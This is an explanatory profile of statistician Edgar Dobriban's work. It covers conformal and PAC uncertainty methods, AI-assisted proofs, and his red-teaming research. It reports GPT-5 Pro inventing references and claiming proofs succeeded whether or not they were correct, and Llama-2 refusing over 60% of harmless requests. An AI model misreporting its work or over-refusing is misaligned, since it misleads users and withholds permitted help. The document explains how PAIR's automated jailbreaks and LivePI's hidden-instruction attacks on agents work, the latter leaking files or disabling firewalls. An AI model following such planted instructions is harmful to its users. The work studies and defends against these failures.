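# Edgar Dobriban on statistical methods and automated jailbreaking of language models

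## Who is Edgar Dobriban, and what does he say about AI?

Edgar Dobriban is a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies when people can rely on the output of a machine-learning system. His joint work in AI safety includes PAIR, an early automated method for finding prompts that defeat a language model's safety training; JailbreakBench, a shared test for such attacks; and LivePI, a test of whether AI agents follow instructions hidden in what they read. He has also written three works alone: a review of statistical methods for generative AI and two papers about proving theorems with AI models. These three contain most of what he has said publicly about AI in general.

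Dobriban grew up in Romania with Hungarian as his first language. He earned a mathematics degree at Princeton in 2012 and a doctorate in statistics at Stanford in 2017, under David Donoho, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Edgar Dobriban chosen to receive 2024 IMS Peter Gavin Hall Early Career Prize* (2024). He started at Wharton in July 2017, according to a course directory, Coursalytics' *Edgar Dobriban*. He was still an assistant professor in February 2023, when *Edgar Dobriban Named 2023 Sloan Research Fellow* (Wojcik, 2023) reported his fellowship. His faculty profile, Wharton's *Edgar Dobriban*, now lists him as an associate professor with a secondary appointment in computer and information science. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics gave him the 2024 Peter Gavin Hall Early Career Prize for work on high-dimensional statistics, multiple testing, uncertainty,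 robustness, fairness and pooled testing for Covid-19. The award citation, on his Wharton department page, does not mention language models or jailbreaks.

### Sampling, safety training and jailbreaks

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are short groups of letters ("encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d"), and adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the text in a huge training set. To answer a prompt, the system computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. An operator can switch the randomness off, but Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that this makes the answer repeatable without making it more likely to be right.

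After this first stage, a model may continue a harmful text as fluently as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations and on rewards (numerical scores for how helpful or safe a response is), so that it is likely to refuse, say, a request for help building a weapon. This safety training does not delete what the model has learned, so an unusual wording of the same request may still draw out the content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

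Commercial providers run the most powerful models on their own machines. Outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the internals. This is called black-box access, and it is all that PAIR and most of the protective methods in Dobriban's review need.

### Statistical wrappers

Dobriban begins the review by observing that generative models "have no guarantees by default" about correctness, consistency or safety, and traces this to sampling. Engineers can give a model a calculator or a web search, but the model still decides by sampling when to call the tool and what to do with the result. They can also constrain the sampling so that the output has the right format, but in 2025 such constraints could not ensure that it was logically correct. Theorists at that time could rigorously analyse only single components, not a whole system.

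Dobriban proposes leaving the model as it is and putting a statistical procedure around it. He calls these procedures "simple tunable wrappers that can be calibrated to meet explicit error budgets". A wrapper has a setting, such as the risk score above which the system withholds its answer. The statistician chooses the setting using calibration data, which played no part in training, so that the rate of some event stays below a chosen limit on new data of the same kind. The method works regardless of how the model works inside, but it requires future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. The limit holds on average over prompts, not for any single answer.

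Dobriban sorts the field into four areas: changing a model's behaviour, diagnosing errors and quantifying uncertainty, evaluating AI systems, and designing interventions and experiments. The first area has the widest range of techniques. Some delete claims from an answer until the rest is reliable enough, or return a set of candidate answers instead of one. Others select prompts that keep risk under control, or send the question to a different model when the risk score is high.

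Dobriban says the methods are "mainly in the research phase", that mainstream products usually do not use them, and that "their eventual usefulness remains to be determined." Another limit matters particularly for safety. The score a wrapper controls may itself be the output of a trained model, such as a reward that stands for safety. The guarantee then covers the score, but the calibration does not establish whether a low-risk score means a safe answer.

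### The density-estimation problem

An unreliable model can still be useful to someone who can check its output, and mathematics is a good field for testing how useful. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, Dobriban (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro helped him finish a problem that he and Patrick Chao, a co-author of PAIR, had been stuck on.

A density is the curve that describes how likely different values of a quantity are. Suppose a statistician has *n* data points and wants to estimate the curve's height at one value, but something has shifted the data slightly. The size of the shift, ε, is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the points have moved. (The classical model in robust statistics, due to Huber, instead lets a small fraction of the data be arbitrarily wrong.) The goal is to find the minimax risk, which is the squared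 error of the best possible method in the worst case. This risk depends on how smooth the curve is, measured by a number *s*, because nobody can estimate a curve that wiggles without restriction. Statisticians have long known that for clean data in *p* dimensions, the risk shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+p)).

Chao and Dobriban started working on the question around February 2021 and posted bounds for the one-dimensional case in August 2023. The part that depends on *n* matched the classical rate. For the part that depends on ε, their lower and upper bounds differed, and they could not tell which to improve. Simulations helped little because there were too many possible densities, shifts and estimators to try. The table compares the old bounds with the final answer, leaving out constant factors.

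| | Error due to the shift, one dimension | For s = 1 | For s = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2023 | ε^(4s/(2s+1)) | ε^(4/3) | 0.002 |
| Optimal rate, 2025 | ε^(4s/(2s+3)) | ε^(4/5) | 0.025 |
| Upper bound, 2023 | ε^(2s/(s+2)) | ε^(2/3) | 0.046 |

So both old bounds were off. The general result is that the risk has the rate

max{ n^(−2s/(2s+p)), ε^(2s/(s+1+p/r)) },

where *r* fixes how the distance averages large and small movements (r = 2 in the table). An ordinary method, kernel smoothing, achieves this rate, with a wider smoothing window once the shift is large enough to matter. Below that size the shift does not change the rate at all. Under Huber's model smoothing can fail badly, which is part of why Dobriban finds the result interesting.

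Starting in October 2025, Dobriban pasted the theorem and its proof into GPT-5 Pro, asked for a better bound, and checked its answers, which took up to 25 minutes to compute. The old proof of the upper bound used only a crude limit on how steeply the smoothing kernel can change. The model suggested following each data point along the straight line from its original position to its shifted one and adding up the kernel's change along the way, which gives a sharper estimate. Dobriban knew the theorem behind this step but had not thought to use it.

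The lower bound requires two densities that differ at the chosen point but are within distance ε of each other. GPT-5 Pro suggested a tool that was new to Dobriban, the dynamic Benamou–Brenier formulation of optimal transport, which treats the change from one density to the other as a flow over time. Any valid flow gives an upper bound on the distance, so one convenient flow is enough to show that the densities are close. Dobriban writes that he would call these contributions "creative" if a human had made them.

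Dealing with GPT-5 Pro's failures took up much of the work. The model invented references and skipped steps, some of which took days to fill in. It cited a textbook to show that a map from the original data to the shifted data exists, but the textbook's results covered only Euclidean distance, and the theorem needed a more general result. The hardest gap to fill was a proof that the density stays bounded along the way. Repeated prompting didn't produce one, but Dobriban eventually saw how to adapt an argument from geometry and wrote a sketch, which the model completed. The model almost always reported success whether or not a proof was correct, and when he pointed out a mistake, it tended to return a longer and more complicated fix. The project took hundreds of queries over a few weeks. He estimates that the same results could otherwise have taken several months.

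Dobriban concluded that "human expertise was indispensable". He argued that nobody could properly use the AI tools of the time for advanced research without years of training in reading and writing proofs, so mathematical education mattered at least as much as before. He also conceded that specialists in optimal transport might find the model's techniques standard, and that the story partly reflected the limits of his own knowledge. That concession narrows the claim of creativity only slightly, because he knew of no one who had published on optimal transport, density estimation and robust statistics together, and so had no obvious person to ask.

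### The Benjamini–Hochberg counterexample

On July 15, 2026, seven months after that note's final version, he reported a much shorter collaboration. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) concerns a method that scientists use when they test many hypotheses at once, such as whether each of thousands of genes is linked to a disease. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Some p-values will be small by chance, which can lead to false findings. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of a study's reported findings that are false, with the fraction set to zero when the study reports none.

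Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure for limiting this rate in 1995. With *m* tests and a target level α, the user finds the largest number *r* such that at least *r* of the p-values are no greater than αr/m, and reports those as findings. The cut-off is therefore looser when many p-values are small. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the false discovery rate stays at or below α when the tests are independent, and later work extended this to certain kinds of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, the guaranteed bound is larger by a factor that grows like the logarithm of *m*.

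Two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data fell between these cases. A two-sided test looks for departures in either direction, and this breaks the arguments that work for one-sided tests. Simulations and partial proofs from 2006 onward all pointed towards control at level α, and Benjamini himself called the evidence "convincing" in 2010 while noting that a full proof was missing. (The "30-year-old" conjecture in the headline of The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture* fits the age of the procedure better than that of the conjecture, which Dobriban puts at twenty years.)

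The counterexample has three blocks of tests: 96 percent have no real effect, 1 percent have moderate effects, and 3 percent have strong effects. A single random factor, common to all the tests, shifts the no-effect scores in one direction and the scores in the other two blocks in the opposite direction, with the largest shift in the strong-effect block. When the factor is large and negative, the real effects stand out more, the procedure makes more findings, and its cut-off loosens. The no-effect scores also move away from zero, so a two-sided test picks them up as false alarms. When the factor is large and positive, false alarms also increase, but the real effects stand out less.

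At α = 0.01, the false discovery rate exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough. The excess comes from rare draws of the common factor. Dividing the paper's certified contributions by the probability of each range gives a share of false discoveries of about 0.6 percent when the factor is within one standard deviation of zero, and about 39 percent when it lies between three and four. Ordinary simulations seldom produce draws in that range, which may be one reason the problem went unnoticed for years.

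The proof divides the range of the factor into a thousand intervals and bounds the false share on each using interval arithmetic, which computes limits guaranteed to contain the true value. Dobriban also simulated the model. With 20,000 tests, the estimated rate was 0.01036 and the 95 percent interval was entirely above 0.01. The intervals for 5,000 and 10,000 tests included 0.01.

Dobriban gave GPT-5.6 Pro the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. The model produced the example, the proof and the code for the numerical certificate in about 90 minutes. He then checked the whole argument and the certificate, had the model add simulations, related work and illustrations, and edited its draft into the final paper.

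An excess of 4 percent over the nominal level is small, and Dobriban asked whether some universal bound limits it. Lihua Lei answered in October, in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026), that no fixed multiple of the nominal level bounds the false discovery rate. His constructions break the guarantee at every nominal level, and the rate can reach about 0.0136 at 0.01 and about 0.063 at 0.05. The ratio of the rate to the nominal level grows without limit as the level shrinks, but only like the square root of a logarithm. The leading terms of his formula put the ratio below two even at a level of one in a million. Lei conjectures that this is the true worst-case growth, and reports that neither he nor GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove it.

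Other follow-ups examine when the procedure remains safe. Zhang's *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) covers the case where no effect is real. Lyu and Wang report in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) that Zhang proves the guarantee holds exactly in this case, for any fixed number of tests, at small enough levels. At those levels, the guarantee can fail only when there are some real effects among the nulls, as in Dobriban's three blocks. *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2026) derives upper and lower limits on the rate from the correlations themselves. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) shows that if correlations fade fast enough with the distance between tests, the inflation does not grow with the number of tests.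 The bound is loose, allowing a rate of about 0.25 in one two-sided example at level 0.01 with no real effects. The procedure remains usable, and Dobriban told followers, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that the original result mattered mainly for theory.

### What was left for the human

In the 2025 account, the human supplied the problem, the first proofs and the missing geometric argument, and spent several weeks making corrections. In the 2026 account, he supplied only a well-known question and a textbook definition, then checked the answer. The July paper contains nothing like the earlier statement that human expertise was indispensable.

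The two tasks are not quite comparable. One example can disprove a conjecture of this kind, and a program can verify the last numerical step, whereas the density problem needed two separate proofs that arrived at the same rate. Checking also still required an expert. If a model reports success whether or not its proof is correct, as GPT-5 Pro did, the proof is of little use until somebody has read it. But the claim that only a trained mathematician could get advanced results out of these systems looks weaker after July, because writing the prompt took no research skill. The training helped in choosing a good question and recognising a correct answer.

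Dobriban told followers that several GPT-5.5 agents had spent about 20 hours on the conjecture without solving it, according to The Decoder. That failure is the best evidence that the models had changed and that the conjecture was not simply easy. Dobriban took it as a sign that "the capability improvement is quite real". He did not think the mathematics itself was especially surprising, since the model had combined known methods in an unusual way. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, called the conjecture "the most interesting open problem in my area of statistics" and said he mourned the days when a key result always meant there was a colleague to celebrate. Dobriban's tone was cheerful ("Exciting times to live in!"). No public statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation came to light.

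## How does PAIR find jailbreaks, and what do the success rates measure?

Researchers can't check whether a jailbreak succeeded as conclusively as a mathematician can check a proof. Someone has to decide whether each response is harmful enough to count, and because automated attacks produce thousands of responses, researchers usually use another model as the judge. The success rates in Dobriban's joint papers therefore depend on the judge as well as on the attack and the target.

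### The attack and its results

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. At the time, attackers either wrote jailbreaks by hand, which was slow, or had a program search for disruptive strings of characters, which usually required access to the model's internals. PAIR uses a second language model, the attacker model, to write the prompts. The attacker model receives a description of the harmful content and proposes a prompt. The target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and tries again. The run ends at the first answer the judge flags, or after 90 attempts.

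The PAIR paper tests the method on 100 harmful behaviours, each a short description of something a model should refuse to produce. In the July 2024 revision, PAIR succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna, a small open model, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. The rate was 4% against Meta's Llama-2, and 3% and 0% against two early Claude models from Anthropic. Successful runs took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target. The best-known earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used about 256,000 queries per behaviour and succeeded on 56% against Vicuna. PAIR's main advances were that it cost less and needed less access to the target model. A successful run against Vicuna took about half a minute and cost three cents. All these models are now obsolete, so the percentages don't show how well PAIR works against current ones.

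A hundred behaviours is also a small sample. If they were a random draw from a larger population of harmful requests, the 88 successes on Vicuna would give a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 93%. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap almost completely, so the results do not show which was easier to attack. Zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. These intervals leave out variation between runs, which may not be small. A later comparison in the same paper gives a success rate of 93% for PAIR's default set-up on Vicuna.

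### The judge's errors

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, then compared six automated judges with the experts' majority vote. They picked Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because they cared most about not calling harmless responses jailbreaks and wanted an open model so that others could repeat the experiment. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 47% of those that were. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote more often, 88% of the time compared with 76% for Llama Guard, but it wrongly flagged 16% of the responses that were not jailbreaks.

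The published percentages fit a sample of 57 harmless responses and 43 jailbreaks, so the 7% comes from four mistakes on the harmless responses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 17%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects such errors to the reported rate. If α is the true share of jailbreaks and the judge sees one response per behaviour, Llama Guard's error rates give an expected reported rate of

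0.53α + 0.07(1 − α).

This cannot exceed 53%, even if every response is a jailbreak. PAIR's reported 88% can exceed that limit because the formula does not describe how PAIR works. PAIR's judge scores up to 90 responses per behaviour, and one flag is enough. If its errors are independent, a judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks will miss three in a row only about 10% of the time.

Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge with false positive rate *f* has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K* of raising at least one false alarm in *K* independent tries. If *f* is 7%, that probability is 52% after 10 tries, 89% after 30 and 99.9% after 90, even if the target model never produces anything harmful.

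The Claude results make it unlikely that false alarms account for all of the 88%, although these numbers alone would allow it. PAIR had up to 9,000 attempts at the Claude model with the 0% score, and a 7% error rate would have produced about 630 false alarms, but there were none. Plain refusals are presumably easy to recognise, and the errors probably cluster among responses that neither refuse nor really help. Vicuna may well have produced more of those than Claude did. The error rates from the 100 labelled pairs therefore don't apply equally to every target, and the published figures are not enough to determine how many of the 88 successes were real.

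A related problem arises when researchers compare attacks that had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a well-known study that gave one method 392 chances per request and GCG a single final response, then declared the first method more effective. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent Llama-2 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. That is close to the 88% that earlier researchers had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though they used a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating exactly which probability a success rate estimates before comparing it with another. This fits the view in Dobriban's 2025 review that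 evaluation is a form of statistical inference.

This criticism applies less to PAIR's own results, because the target models ran with randomness switched off. Repeating the unaltered request would mostly have produced the same answer, so the gains must have come largely from the changes to the prompt or from their effect on the judge's verdicts.

### JailbreakBench

By 2024, papers on jailbreaks used different requests, judges and ways of counting, and many withheld their prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offered a common standard. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. About half are new, and the rest come from earlier collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to help show whether a model refuses everything. The benchmark also fixes the versions and settings of the target models and the judge,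 and requires a stated threat model, meaning an account of what the attacker can see and change. An online archive stores the prompts and responses, and a leaderboard ranks attacks and defences. The leaderboard is modelled on one for the adversarial robustness of image classifiers.

The judge was tested on more examples than PAIR's judge was. The test set contained 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, which three experts labelled, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

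| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

JailbreakBench uses Llama-3-70B as its judge because it was about as accurate as GPT-4 and its weights are public, so no company can change it between papers. The benchmark barred attackers from using this judge during the search so that attacks could not learn to exploit its mistakes. The official evaluation takes one finished prompt per behaviour, which gives the judge one chance at a false alarm instead of 90.

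PAIR's results changed a good deal under the new rules, although the behaviours and the versions of the target models were the same:

| Target | PAIR paper, Llama Guard | JailbreakBench, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 34% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% |

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grew from 3 percentage points to 37. Differences between runs may explain part of this, but the two papers give different impressions of how much safer GPT-4 was.

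Correcting such figures with the judge's known error rates gives a plausible 27% for GPT-4 but an impossible minus 14% for Llama-2. The negative result again suggests that the judge makes far fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the labelled sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring judge error separately for each target and each attack, which JailbreakBench's single table does not do.

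Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless counterparts and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama-2's resistance to attack was probably over-caution.

Within two months, researchers were using the benchmark, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still cited it as a shared framework, but ran their own tests on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection. JailbreakBench promised periodic updates to its judge and tests, which it needs because its four original target models are several generations old.

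### Answers that help nobody

A model can stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors claimed 43% success against GPT-4, and got mostly vague or incoherent text. They then had five people rate the harmfulness of 1,361 responses, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, and an early judge prompt from PAIR overrated them by 0.15. Their own judge, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is, was off by only 0.01.

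This criticism applies more to PAIR's percentages than to the method. Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreak methods with the stricter judge. Most did badly, but PAIR was among the few they called effective.

Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap on three small open models. PAIR succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and on 8% to 34% when another model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. Under the stricter judge, the success rate of a translation-based attack fell from 96% to 2.7%, which moved it from first to last among eight attacks. In 31 of 50 final responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. These tests gave PAIR only nine attempts per request, and nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels, so its figures are not the true rates either.

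Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they tried the same jailbreaks on a model without safety training and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which covers 28 jailbreaks, five biology tests and five Claude models, reports that this loss is now much smaller. More capable models lost less, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks, though performance on reasoning-heavy tasks still tended to drop. Most of these jailbreaks do not get past the filters on current products, but developers can no longer assume that one that does will produce a useless answer.

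### Current models

Researchers still use PAIR to test new models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a suite of 46 tests and applies the suite to more than 120 models. GPT-5 ranked first overall, but the ranking also covers areas such as privacy and code security, so it does not measure resistance to PAIR. *aiXamine* also reports that training can sharply reduce a model's robustness. On the same base architecture, a robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 when developers trained a model on another model's outputs without a later correction based on its own outputs.

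*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that PAIR succeeded in 7.7% of 4,346 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8. On Claude Fable 5, it succeeded in 4.7% of 3,766 attempts, in a run that covered only about half of the harm subcategories. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. This panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes flagged by the attack's own scorer on Opus 4.8, and 29.6% on Fable 5. This implies that PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been about 49% by the scorer alone. The judges also disagreed with each other. Four of them each rated between 58% and 67% of all the attempts they reviewed as harmful, while the fifth rated only 20% as harmful.

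Franco's rates and the 2023 rates are not directly comparable, because the requests, the judges and the unit of counting all differ. Resistance to jailbreaks has also not improved steadily. Franco ran two other automated attacks in full on three Claude models, and the newest, Fable 5.1, had the highest attack success rate, at 8.2% compared with 2.7% for Fable 5. A newer attacker model may explain some of the difference.

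Human experts can still bypass language models' safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says safeguards are improving but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

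### The case for publishing attacks

Publishing working attacks is risky, and many researchers had withheld theirs. Chao and colleagues defend JailbreakBench's open archive by arguing that the code for most attacks was already public and that search engines could supply most of the information the prompts get from models. They also expect developers to use the prompts to train safer models. They showed their results to leading AI companies before release.

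The argument about search engines was reasonable for the models of 2024. It weakens as models become able to help with tasks that a web search can't, particularly now that the strongest models lose so little of their ability when jailbroken. The argument from training data has held up better, because developers cannot train against attacks they have never seen.

### LivePI: attacks on agents

PAIR and JailbreakBench test what a model writes. An AI agent can also send email, run code or move money, and it reads a lot of material written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material and the agent follows them. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested such attacks with OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to tools such as email, chat and a web browser.

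LivePI runs on a real virtual machine with working test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, whereas earlier tests mostly simulated the agent's surroundings. Its 169 cases combine seven channels, twelve types of attack and five malicious goals, such as leaking private files or switching off the firewall. An attack counts as successful only if the hidden text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A model judges this from the record of the run, and the researchers also check for evidence such as sent messages and transactions, which makes the verdict more reliable than a judgment about whether a text is harmful.

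| Channel (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web notes (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
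| All but group chats (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The group-chat result comes at least partly from a fault in the software around the models. OpenClaw passed messages from any group member to the model under the same label as the user's own instructions. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 came through this channel, and excluding it lowers the model's attack success rate from 10.7% to 1.9%. The overall rates also depend on how many cases Zhao and colleagues wrote for each channel. If the five channels in the table counted equally, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 30%. The repository figures rest on only four cases, and four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of about 50%. Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as a warning of severe failures, not as an estimate of how common such failures are.

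They also built a defence with two layers. The first scans incoming text for suspicious instructions. The second checks each action before the agent carries it out, and allows it, blocks it or asks a human. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. The defence rarely interrupted harmless tasks, sending eight of 899 tool calls to a human and blocking one.

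LivePI counts an attack as stopped when the defence passes the action to a human, so the zero assumes that the human says no. Seven of the defence's rules were written specifically for the resources that LivePI's attacks target, and the paper does not claim that the defence offers general protection. Each case was run only once, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the judge comes from the same family as one of the models under test. The defended run also reused the original attacks. JailbreakBench had warned in 2024 that attacks not tailored to a defence give only a lower bound on how often it can fail.

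## When can a model's stated uncertainty be trusted?

An attack success rate measures how often a model fails when a tester is trying to make it fail. Someone who asks an ordinary question needs to know the chance that this particular answer is wrong. Models can state their confidence ("I am 80% sure"), but Dobriban warns in his 2025 review that such statements are not reliable by default. The probabilities a model computes while sampling have a similar weakness, because they measure how likely the text is, and likely text may be false. Much of Dobriban's joint work on uncertainty therefore uses calibration data to determine how far a model's score can be trusted.

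### Limiting how often a system refuses

The review's worked example is the wrapper that withholds an answer when the risk score is too high. Suppose the operator wants to refuse at most 10% of future prompts and has 99 calibration prompts. The operator generates a response to each prompt, computes its risk score, and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest score.

This works if the next prompt comes from the same source as the other 99. The 100 scores are then exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have arrived in any order, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if it ranks from 91st to 100th, so the chance of a refusal is 10% (ignoring ties). With *n* calibration prompts and a limit of α on that chance, the threshold is the calibration score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The argument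 doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

The 10% limits how often the system refuses, but not how often its remaining answers are wrong. For a model that errs on 30% of prompts, the same guarantee holds in both of these cases. If the risk score is unrelated to correctness, the system refuses a random tenth of the prompts and still gets 30% of the rest wrong. If the score is perfect, every refusal prevents an error, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls to 22%.

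To control errors, the operator needs calibration examples with known answers. Methods based on this ranking argument are called conformal prediction. They usually deal with tasks that have a fixed list of possible labels, such as diagnoses. The model gives each label a score, and the prediction set contains every label that scores at or above a threshold. The operator picks the threshold based on the true labels' scores in the calibration examples. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then larger and so less informative.

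### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

The 10% in the refusal example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over prompts. An operator has only one calibration set, and it may be unrepresentative. With 99 prompts in each set, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold with a refusal rate above 10% on future prompts.

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, offered a stronger guarantee for deep networks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If *S* is the calibration set and *C*(*X*) is the prediction set for an input *X* with true label *Y*, the guarantee is

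P_S [ P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The prediction sets miss the true label at most a fraction ε of the time, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Sangdon Park, Osbert Bastani, Nikolai Matni and Insup Lee wrote this paper without Dobriban, and they say their main bound is equivalent to an earlier result by Vladimir Vovk. Dobriban joined Park, Bastani and Lee for the extensions described below.

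The rule for choosing the threshold uses the binomial distribution. With *m* calibration examples, let *k* be the largest whole number for which

Σ_{i=0}^{k} (m choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m−i) ≤ δ.

The sum is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer misses if the true miss rate is exactly ε. The operator then chooses the highest threshold that gives at most *k* misses on the calibration data, which produces the smallest sets.

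For 100 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the probability of four or fewer misses is 0.024 and of five or fewer is 0.058, so the rule allows four. An operator who allowed ten misses to match the 10% limit would exceed that limit about 58% of the time. The rule is less strict with more data, allowing 84 misses in 1,000 examples. With fewer than 29 examples, even zero misses is not enough evidence, and the only safe prediction set is the full list of labels.

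### Covariate shift

These guarantees can fail when the new data differ from the calibration data, because a new score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Its example is a driving system that learns from day and night images and then operates only at night.

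Their fix turns the old calibration set into a sample from the new setting. Each input *x* has an importance weight, *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), its probability density in the new setting divided by its density in the old one. If no weight exceeds *b*, the algorithm keeps each calibration example with probability *w*(*x*)/*b* and discards the rest, a technique called rejection sampling. The remaining examples have the new setting's mix of inputs, and the binomial rule applies to them. On average only *m*/*b* of the *m* examples remain, so a severe shift can leave little data.

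In practice the weights are unknown, so Park and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled examples of the new setting. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, sort the inputs into ten bins by its output, and compare the number of old and new inputs in each bin. This gives an interval for each weight. The algorithm then takes the worst case, using the top of the interval for examples that the prediction set misses and the bottom for examples it gets right.

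The main experiment used DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The calibration data covered all six styles, and each test used only one. The limit on misses was 10%, and δ was one in 100,000. The table gives averages over 100 trials.

| Test images | Missed, uncorrected | Labels per set | Missed, corrected | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 9.4% | 10.5 | 7.0% | 17.0 |
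| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Photographs | 7.9% | 8.7 | 6.8% | 11.8 |
| Clip art | 10.5% | 10.2 | 6.0% | 25.7 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The correction kept the miss rate under 10% everywhere, but on infographics this required sets of 216 of the 345 labels. The underlying network misclassified 71% of those images, and no choice of threshold can fix that. A user can at least tell from a set that large that the model's prediction is very uncertain.

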